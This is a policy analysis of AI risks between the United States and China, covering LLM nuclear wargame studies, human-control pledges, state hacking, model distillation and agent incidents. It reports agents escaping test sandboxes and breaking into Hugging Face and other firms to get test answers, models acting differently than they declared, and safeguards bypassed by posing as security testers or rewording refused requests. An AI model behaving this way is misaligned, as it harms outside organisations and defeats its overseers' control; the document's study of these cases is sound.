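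Beijing has more reason to worry than Washington because it has far fewer warheads. It could respond by building more, keeping them on higher alert or allowing local commanders to fire without orders. The last two would make an accidental launch more likely, even if the American system that Beijing feared did not exist.

Calmer relations help less with this fear, because a government can change its intentions in a day and would still have any system it had built for tracking submarines. A government also can't easily prove that it doesn't have such a system. When relations are good, though, a government can still conclude that a first strike is too unlikely to justify putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert.

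Sisson and Jiang propose more specific limits. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. Neither government has publicly endorsed these limits, which would not stop either country from searching for the other's launchers.

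### The first experiments with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic in simplified simulations of conflict and found that several tended to escalate.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams drawn from 214 experts played through the crisis, and language models simulated such teams. The humans and models broadly agreed, but differed significantly in particular actions and in their strategic tendencies.

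The models were poor at imitating different kinds of people. Their play did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A government that used such a model to predict a rival might get much the same forecast for a cautious leader as for a reckless one. These models are now long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how newer ones would perform, but it is a reason to test them.

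Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models in Lamparth and colleagues' study as significantly more aggressive than the humans. This goes further than Lamparth and colleagues' own summary, which reports differences but does not say they all ran in one direction.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, then ran a much longer experiment. He had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology, and the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

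On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the other side's next move. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the declared intention. Both sides chose before either saw the other's move. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

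"Territory", which stood for strategic advantage in general, moved towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action. A lead of five points ended the game. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had an earlier deadline set by the scenario. Payne also gave actions at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

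| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 1 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, in about 7% of choices.

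The models behaved very differently. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further than it had declared once they rose. Gemini's actions matched its declared intentions only half the time. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but was far more aggressive when a deadline made defeat final.

GPT-5.2's sample is small, but if deadlines made no difference, all six of its wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so something else in the scenarios might explain part of the difference.

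Accidents happened in 86% of the games. In one, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. In another, the same rule escalated a final nuclear warning to all-out war. A few of Payne's footnotes describe both escalations as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main results attribute them to accidents. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war, which it did by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared a first strike.

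The models sometimes treated an accident as an opportunity. After one accident, Gemini concluded that its opponent must now believe it was more reckless than it was, and chose to use that reputation to keep its gains. A government might be tempted to do the same after a drone malfunction instead of admitting the fault.

Payne's results also bear on whether leaders should trust machine advice. Claude's forecasts were generally good in games without a deadline. In one deadline game, it was nearly four points ahead on the eleventh of 12 turns and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. A human leader who had watched Claude forecast well for ten turns would have had every reason to believe its forecast on the eleventh.

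### What the simulations can show about governments

Experiments like Payne's are most useful to a defence ministry considering a language model as an adviser. They suggest that a model that looks restrained in ordinary tests might recommend nuclear strikes when given a deadline, so Payne recommends testing models under different time limits. The models he used are already several generations old.

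The simulations cannot show how likely two governments are to go to war. Nuclear powers have gone through about 80 years of crises without using nuclear weapons on each other, while the models in Payne's simulations used them in 20 of 21 games. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the real world may have been lucky.

The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, every game produced a winner, and mutual destruction required both sides to choose all-out war on the same turn. A real government would expect retaliation even if it fired first. Under these rules, a model that made no concessions may only have been playing well. The differences between the three models are a more reliable finding, because all three played under the same rules and still differed greatly.

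The tournament also cannot show whether better relations would have helped, because the two states were always hostile. Payne has published the code, so researchers could rerun the games and change only the history between the countries, for example by adding a recent summit and a trade deal. The games in which models played copies of themselves suggest that believing the other side helps only when that side is committed to restraint. Two copies of Claude considered each other highly credible but reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also considered each other credible, and went no further than nuclear posturing in 40 turns.

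### The promises in Lima and Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders have twice reached an understanding about human control of military decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording that Lonergan quotes.

The second understanding came from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a television interview the next day, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the administration's term for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

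The first version covers every military decision, including whether a ship's defences fire at an incoming drone. The other two cover only major operations, and Bessent did not say what counts as major.

The Chinese account is different again. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Neither this report nor Xinhua's longer one in Chinese mentions military decisions, although the longer one says Trump named superintelligence as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy.

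| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only major ones | AI in general |
| What humans must do | Keep control | Be involved | Keep control |
| Who is committed | Both leaders | Both leaders | Nobody in particular, since Xi was saying what the two countries should do |

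Bessent could still be right despite Beijing's silence. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told the UN in June that weapons should remain under human control, so the idea fits Chinese policy. Chinese officials may have preferred a general phrase that commits their armed forces to less. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

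### What an unverified promise achieves

Inspectors cannot check either promise. A missile battery looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a program decides when it fires, and a technician might be able to switch between the two in minutes.

One argument for making such promises anyway is that neither side has much reason to cheat on the Lima statement, since no president wants software to start a nuclear war without his approval. A public commitment may also strengthen cautious officials at home, because a general who proposed letting a computer launch missiles would have to explain why the president should break his word. Lonergan compares the two governments' planned AI talks and incident channel to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to make each superpower's behaviour easier for the other to understand. The Shenzhen understanding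 fits that description too.

The two countries can also broaden their promises. The one made in Lima covered only nuclear weapons, while the one made in Shenzhen, if Bessent described it correctly, extends to ordinary military operations. In September, Trump rejected any global mechanism to control AI, yet by Bessent's account he accepted this limit in a meeting with Xi two months later.

One objection is that both sides will be most tempted to break the promise in fights between drones or cyber defences, where the side that waits for a human may lose and each will suspect that the other has stopped waiting. Automation has some appeal even in nuclear strategy. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that automated systems may make nuclear threats more believable, because they leave humans less able to back down. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace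 Research Institute wrote in February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems despite agreeing on human control, according to AsiaOne.

A more serious objection is that both governments could keep the promise and still go to war by accident. An officer who has ninety seconds to accept or reject a machine's recommendation counts as "involved", and so does one who approves a list of 200 targets without reading it. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different amount of autonomy. A useful definition would specify how long the human must have to decide, what information they must see besides the machine's recommendation, and whether the rule covers cyberattacks and defensive fire.

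The promises probably reduce the danger a little, mainly by making it harder for either military to remove people from the most important decisions. They do almost nothing about short warning times, misplaced trust in machines or fear of a disarming strike. The Lima statement suggests that leaders can make such promises without warm relations, since Biden had spent two years tightening chip controls on China when he and Xi agreed to it. Warmer relations may matter more for the next step, agreeing on definitions, because each side would have to tell a rival something about how its own forces make decisions.

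It may also be unclear who would negotiate those definitions. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI, but the Treasury secretary was the official who described the Shenzhen understanding.

The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and they are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the Chinese text of the plan mentions military decisions, Beijing will have confirmed in writing what so far rests mainly on Bessent's word.

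## State hacking, model theft and repression under rivalry

The understandings in Lima and Shenzhen concerned armed forces. Spies and police also use AI, mostly in secret and in peacetime. Some use it against a rival state, to break into its networks, steal its technology, spread propaganda or help build weapons. Others use it to watch and punish their own government's critics. Calmer relations are more likely to restrain what states do to each other than what they do to their own citizens.

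### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

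Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had tricked it by posing as security professionals testing defences. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each break-in, according to a shorter account by Anthropic. In one data theft, the model worked for two to six hours while a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that ratio, one operator could in principle oversee about 20 such thefts at once.

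The model also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its findings. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although models have improved a great deal since.

China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic describes the hacking operation in detail and has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran it. It does not explain what connects the group to the state, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

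### Hacking in a year of summits

The 2025 campaign took place during a year of disputes over tariffs and rare earths. Relations were warmer in 2026, but the hacking seems to have continued. Constantin (2026) reported in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that American officials thought China-linked hackers were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool for defending networks that a Chinese engineer had released that summer, so the attacks came after the two governments agreed in May to hold AI talks.

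It is unclear how serious the breaches were. Beijing denies American accusations of this kind, as AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes. Artex's developer withdrew the code in October, but modified copies still circulate, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack and increases the risk of blaming the wrong country.

Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told The New York Times that China's hackers are often among the first to use a better tool. If so, the amount of spying may depend more on the arrival of such tools than on the state of US–China relations.

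### Copying American models

A company or government can steal a model's weights, which gives it an exact copy. It can also train its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies forbid competitors to distil their models.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and other US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives figures for several companies that Anthropic says copied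 Claude. The daily averages below are calculated from the totals it reports.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
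| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic says the companies reached Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. By doing so, Moonshot sent an American company surveillance data from a user who probably worked with China's armed forces, and DeepSeek sent it working passwords for a Russian government database. It is hard to imagine a Chinese security agency approving this, so the companies were more likely acting for commercial reasons than following orders.

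Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. That is a reasonable defence of distillation itself, but Anthropic objects to the fraud and the lack of permission. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, since *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July it cited copying when it asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic's figures show how often Chinese companies used Claude, but not how much their models improved as a result.

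Calmer relations would probably do little to stop distillation. It saves money and compute, which Chinese developers are short of, and chip controls may even encourage it. Distillation matters for safety because Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on its answers. Anthropic found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

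Theft of model weights should depend more on US–China relations, because a government that expects to lose a decisive race has a much stronger reason to steal them. In December the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to sophisticated state hackers. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic replied that these assessments came from RAND, which had not had access to Anthropic's systems.

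### What is known about American operations

The United States also hacks other countries, but much less is public about how its agencies use AI to do it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about American intelligence operations. The security company FireEye thought the leak had made it harder for Washington to complain about Chinese hacking (*Redline Drawn*, 2016). American companies such as Twenty now sell offensive hacking services, and Constantin quotes Twenty's head on the strengths and weaknesses of Artex. The Pentagon's contracts with leading AI developers show that it wants their models, but they don't show whether its hackers use them.

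Much of the public evidence on AI-assisted hacking comes from American companies that catch foreign users breaking their rules. Anthropic describes state-linked users from China, Russia, Iran, Mali and the United Arab Emirates. An American intelligence agency would more likely use a model under contract, and the supplier would have little reason to publish what the agency did. The lack of a well-documented American equivalent to the 2025 campaign is therefore weak evidence of American restraint.

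### What the 2015 agreement changed

The two governments have tried to limit hacking before. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The promise did not cover spying for political or military purposes, which Washington wanted its own agencies to keep doing (The Diplomat, 2018), so breaking into the CIA's network would not have violated it.

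Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90% in two years. But FireEye, which supplied the figures, found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against a foreign state's personnel. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes.

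Washington had threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit, so the agreement did not come from warm relations either. The Council on Foreign Relations said the threat seemed to have worked. Others doubted that American pressure mattered that much. One theory in MIT Technology Review was that commercial theft had never been much of a priority for China's central government.

Some hackers carried on or changed targets. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

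By 2018, people disagreed about whether China was still keeping its promise. In April, CNAS (2018) found "fairly limited evidence" of obvious violations, partly because the agreement's vague terms made violations hard to prove. The US Trade Representative had alleged violations that spring, but in a report that helped to justify tariffs (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In September, an Australian study found that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany. Segal adds in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose attacks were more selective and skilful.

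China may have kept the agreement while it valued the relationship and dropped it as the trade dispute grew, or it may only have paused its hacking while it built a more skilful force. The evidence fits both accounts, because more skilful hackers are harder to detect. Either way, the threat of specific penalties probably influenced China more than goodwill did.

### Surveillance at home and abroad

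Anthropic's 2026 report shows that police use of AI in China has become routine. A municipal police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion, search a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student used it to pick out ten private citizens for the authorities to intercept, question or watch. Claude refused an earlier version of the request but complied after the student reworded it. A state security bureau wrote a manual explaining its methods to other staff.

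Other Chinese users monitored people abroad. They built files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Taiwanese church leaders, and asked Claude for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. One user who knew no Arabic used Claude to translate conversations while trying to recruit people to inform on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

AI-assisted state surveillance can develop without great-power rivalry. In Mali, which has no part in the AI race, a consultant used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. The system lets the intelligence service produce a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the system runs on local models and still works.

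Diplomacy has had little visible effect on repression in China. When Obama and Xi announced the hacking agreement at a press conference in 2015, Obama criticised China for restricting journalists and lawyers and closing churches. Xi answered that countries must be free to choose their own path, and offered further dialogue on human rights.

Hostility may still make repression somewhat worse. The state security bureau's reports described major human rights organisations as hostile forces, and a government that fears foreign subversion can more easily treat critics as foreign agents. But calmer relations could leave dissidents worse off if Washington became less willing to protest on their behalf.

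### How rivalry could concentrate power

Rivalry gives governments reasons to keep AI secret. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, AsiaOne reported. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it can help to fix a flaw in encryption or exploit it. The case for exploiting it secretly grows stronger as relations worsen, and legislators who do not know about such an operation cannot restrain it.

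Fear of a rival can also justify emergency powers. Suppose a president declares that China is about to overtake America and orders AI companies to reserve half their compute for the government. The order might be reasonable for a month. But the president would decide when the emergency was over, and could meanwhile use the compute to watch political opponents.

Security agencies may gain control of AI more gradually, by getting the best models first or by vetting which ones companies may release. According to *Dark models* (Lee 2026), in mid-September 2026 Trump responded to industry leaders' calls for a slowdown by announcing a new agency, AI Force. The announcement alone does not show that security officials are taking control of AI.

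AI makes all of this more dangerous because it can replace people who might refuse an order or, like Snowden, tell the public about it. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit for investigating religious groups that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month.

These arguments are mainly about what could happen. If they are right, rivalry could change the United States more than China, because American courts, legislators and companies can still resist the security agencies, while the Communist Party already controls China's courts, legislature and police.

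### Which kinds of misuse depend on relations

Influence campaigns, unlike preparations for war, do not require hostility between states. Anthropic linked one influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a partner of the United States. It used about 300 fake influencer accounts and included files on 18 members of the European Parliament. In the year of the US-Israeli war with Iran, an Iran-linked user had Claude help compile targeting handbooks on American naval forces.

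The ratings below are judgements based on this uneven evidence.

| Use of AI by states | Likely effect of calmer relations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to sabotage a rival's power or communications | Large reduction | The preparations are useful mainly in a war |
| Weapons programmes | Some reduction | Fear of war drives them, but the Soviet biological programme outlasted a thaw |
| Stealing a frontier model's weights | Some reduction | Fear of permanent defeat makes theft more attractive, but the weights are valuable anyway |
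| Commercial hacking | Some reduction, if penalties back a specific promise | The fall in hacking after 2014 followed criminal charges |
| Spying on governments | Little change | It continued through the summits of 2026 |
| Distillation | Little change | Companies do it to save money and compute |
| Influence campaigns | Little change | States also run them against countries they get on with |
| Surveillance of a state's own citizens | Little change, and possibly an increase | Its causes are mostly domestic |
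| Concentration of power | Some reduction, mostly in the United States | Rivalry weakens the case for checks on security agencies |

Progress on sabotage would be hard to see. A hacker who enters a power company's network to read its email may also leave behind a way to switch off the power, and the company may not know whether the hacker intended espionage or sabotage.

The general case for calmer relations is only slightly weaker because of their weak effect on several of these uses. In the earlier example with three dangers, suppose harmful use by states is one of the two 2% dangers. If better relations cut it by a tenth and the other two dangers by a quarter, the total chance of disaster falls from 8.8% to 6.9%. Cutting all three by a quarter would bring it to 6.6%.

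## AI incidents mistaken for attacks, and the channels for explaining them

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations during tests unrelated to them. This made it less certain that somebody had sent a hacker found in, for example, a power company's network, as governments usually assume. Between the United States and China, the most dangerous misattribution (blaming the wrong actor for an event) would be to mistake such an accident for an attack ordered by the other government.

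### From an intrusion to an accusation

Suppose engineers at a Chinese port discover that something has copied passwords from the computers that control its cranes. It tried thousands of actions in a few hours, so they conclude it was an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions.

They then trace it to a rented server in Singapore, and whoever rented the server seems to be in Virginia. The agent's commands seem to come from an American model. None of this shows who was responsible. Hackers routinely work through other people's computers, and the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude. An open-weight model would be even weaker evidence, because anyone could be running it.

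Officials in Beijing now have to decide what the intrusion means. An American intelligence agency may have ordered it, criminals may have used an American model, or an American company may have lost control of an agent during a test. An agency may also have ordered an operation in which its agent attacked something nobody had chosen. The traces on the port's computers could look the same in all four cases. The last case could become more common. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that rivalry pushes states to field autonomous cyber weapons before fully testing them.

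Officials will therefore rely heavily on what they already believe about the other government. Xiao warns that when trust is low, leaders may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and might retaliate for an accident.

Real hacking operations make innocent explanations harder to believe. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model in offensive operations. A month later, Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5 had got into a company's systems during a test. A Chinese analyst who recognised Mythos in an intrusion would have good reason to suspect the NSA, even if the cause was another test.

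Governments can also mistake a state-backed group for an ordinary criminal one. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum, issued in the summer of 2026, that sets up a programme for private American companies to hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision. Officials are to assume that a group has no connection to a foreign government unless intelligence agencies can clearly show one. This makes Washington less likely to blame Beijing for the work of a gang. But an American contractor might attack a group that secretly works for Chinese intelligence, and Beijing would probably treat that as an attack by the US government.

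### The escaped agents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the agents escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into customer accounts at other companies and part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

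Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous agent. The company did not know where the attack came from or which model the agent used, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its analysts thought the agent had acted alone, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, talked about catching the attack before "the initiating humans" got involved (Fortune, 2026).

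The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, but people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that this happened only after the FBI had been notified (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). OpenAI notified Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*) and announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

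OpenAI could have found out sooner. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese state company instead, Chinese investigators would have known for at least five days after the attack ended that an AI agent had attacked them, while nobody in Washington could have explained why. If Beijing had asked, American officials might have sincerely but wrongly denied any American involvement, and their denial would have looked like a lie when the truth came out.

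Even a prompt confession might not have ended suspicion of a deliberate attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's first account of how the agents got in differed materially from Hugging Face's. The discrepancy did little harm between two American companies that were working together, and Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Chinese investigators who found such a discrepancy in an American explanation would have had less reason to assume good faith.

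The agents' behaviour would also have looked deliberate, because they chose a target, stole credentials and kept going until they succeeded, much as a spy would. Some experts dispute that they "went rogue". "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward told Scientific American. The agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, but in ways it had not intended.

Other developers had similar accidents. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected to the internet. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company it had not targeted. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, according to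 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The table below draws on the programmer Simon Willison's running list of such cases (2026), Anthropic's reports and The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

| Whose agents | What they did | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May | Outside researchers reported it in September |
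| OpenAI's | Edited pages on Wikimedia sites, from May | The Wikimedia Foundation investigated and reported it in October |
| Google's | Broke into three companies in May | Google knew in July but confirmed it only in September, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic's | Broke into three organisations, the first in April | Anthropic found out on 24 July and began telling them on 27 July |
| Meta's | Broke into one unnamed company | Meta confirmed it in August |
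| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | Took 19 unauthorised actions online in late July, some aimed at real people | The institute reported it on 4 August |
| Anthropic's | Sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | The press identified the website in October |

Most of the companies in these cases are unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were Chinese. All the agents ran on American models. Chinese developers may have had similar accidents and kept quiet, as Google did for two months. Google said it did not need to disclose its case because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

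Within a few months, models from four leading American companies broke into other people's systems. From abroad, this could look like a coordinated campaign of attacks. Irregular, a contractor, had been running security tests for all four companies, and several of the break-ins happened because some of its test environments were accidentally connected to the internet. A foreign intelligence agency would have had no easy way to find that out.

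### What a warning is worth

An early warning could help officials tell an accident from an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese analyst thinks the intrusion at the port is 70% likely to be an attack ordered by Washington and 30% likely to be an accident. The analyst expects Washington to send a warning in 60% of accidents, and a false warning in 20% of attacks to hide what it was doing.

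Out of 100 such intrusions, 70 would be attacks, and 14 of those would come with a false warning. The other 30 would be accidents, 18 of them with an honest warning. So if a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an attack is 14 out of 32, or about 44%. If no warning arrives, 56 attacks and 12 accidents remain, so the chance is about 82%.

As with a missile alarm, the result depends on how suspicious the analyst was to begin with.

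| Suspicion at the start | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (calm relations) | 13% | 46% |
| 70% (poor relations) | 44% | 82% |
| 90% (a severe crisis) | 75% | 95% |

If Beijing would retaliate once it was more than 60% sure of an attack, a warning would change its decision only in the middle row. In calm times Beijing would hold back anyway, and in a severe crisis it would retaliate despite the warning. A channel is therefore most useful when relations are bad but have not yet broken down. Calmer relations make retaliation less likely with or without a warning.

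A more reliable channel would also make silence look more suspicious. If Washington warned Beijing of 90% of accidents, a warning would lower Beijing's suspicion of an attack from 70% to 34%, but silence would raise it to 95%. This is dangerous because a government can't report an accident that nobody has noticed. OpenAI took about a week to find its escape, and Anthropic took more than three months to find its earliest one. The affected country should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions, and the other should be able to answer that it doesn't know yet and is investigating.

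The 60% figure may be too high. If Washington warned of only 20% of accidents, the same as its rate of false warnings, the analyst would learn nothing from a warning. Companies would have to monitor their agents better and report escapes to their own government before that government could warn another. They have legal reasons to hesitate. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states told it to preserve documents.

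### Hotlines that nobody answered

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces. These have worked poorly in crises, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a July 2026 IAPS proposal by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh.

In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said it had targeted the building by mistake. Calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered then and again in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island and the Chinese pilot died.

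The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is the closest historical parallel to an AI accident. Washington eventually explained the mistake in detail, and Beijing called the explanation unconvincing. With a working phone line, Chinese leaders would have heard the American account sooner, but they still would not have believed that the world's most advanced air force had hit the embassy because of a bad map.

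The Defense Telephone Link is too slow for AI incidents because each call requires 48 hours' notice. If the port had requested a call when its intruder arrived, and the attack had moved as fast as the one on Hugging Face, the attack would have been nearly over by the time the call took place. The people on the call might also lack the expertise to judge whether an explanation about a runaway agent made sense.

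China also did not use the line during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. This time China was the side claiming that an intrusion was accidental. Beijing said the balloon was a civilian one that had blown off course, while Washington said it was for spying.

Regular meetings have a somewhat better record. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, US and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision, and China cancelled the meetings after Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in 2024. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an IAPS proposal of September 2026, Godek and Elmgren infer from this and similar talks that Washington and Beijing can keep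 a dialogue going if it meets regularly, covers a narrow subject and gives both sides something useful.

That is a reasonable reading, though it applies to talks held in ordinary times. Officers who meet each year can get to know each other and agree on what counts as a dangerous manoeuvre, but this doesn't ensure that anyone will answer the phone in a severe crisis.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

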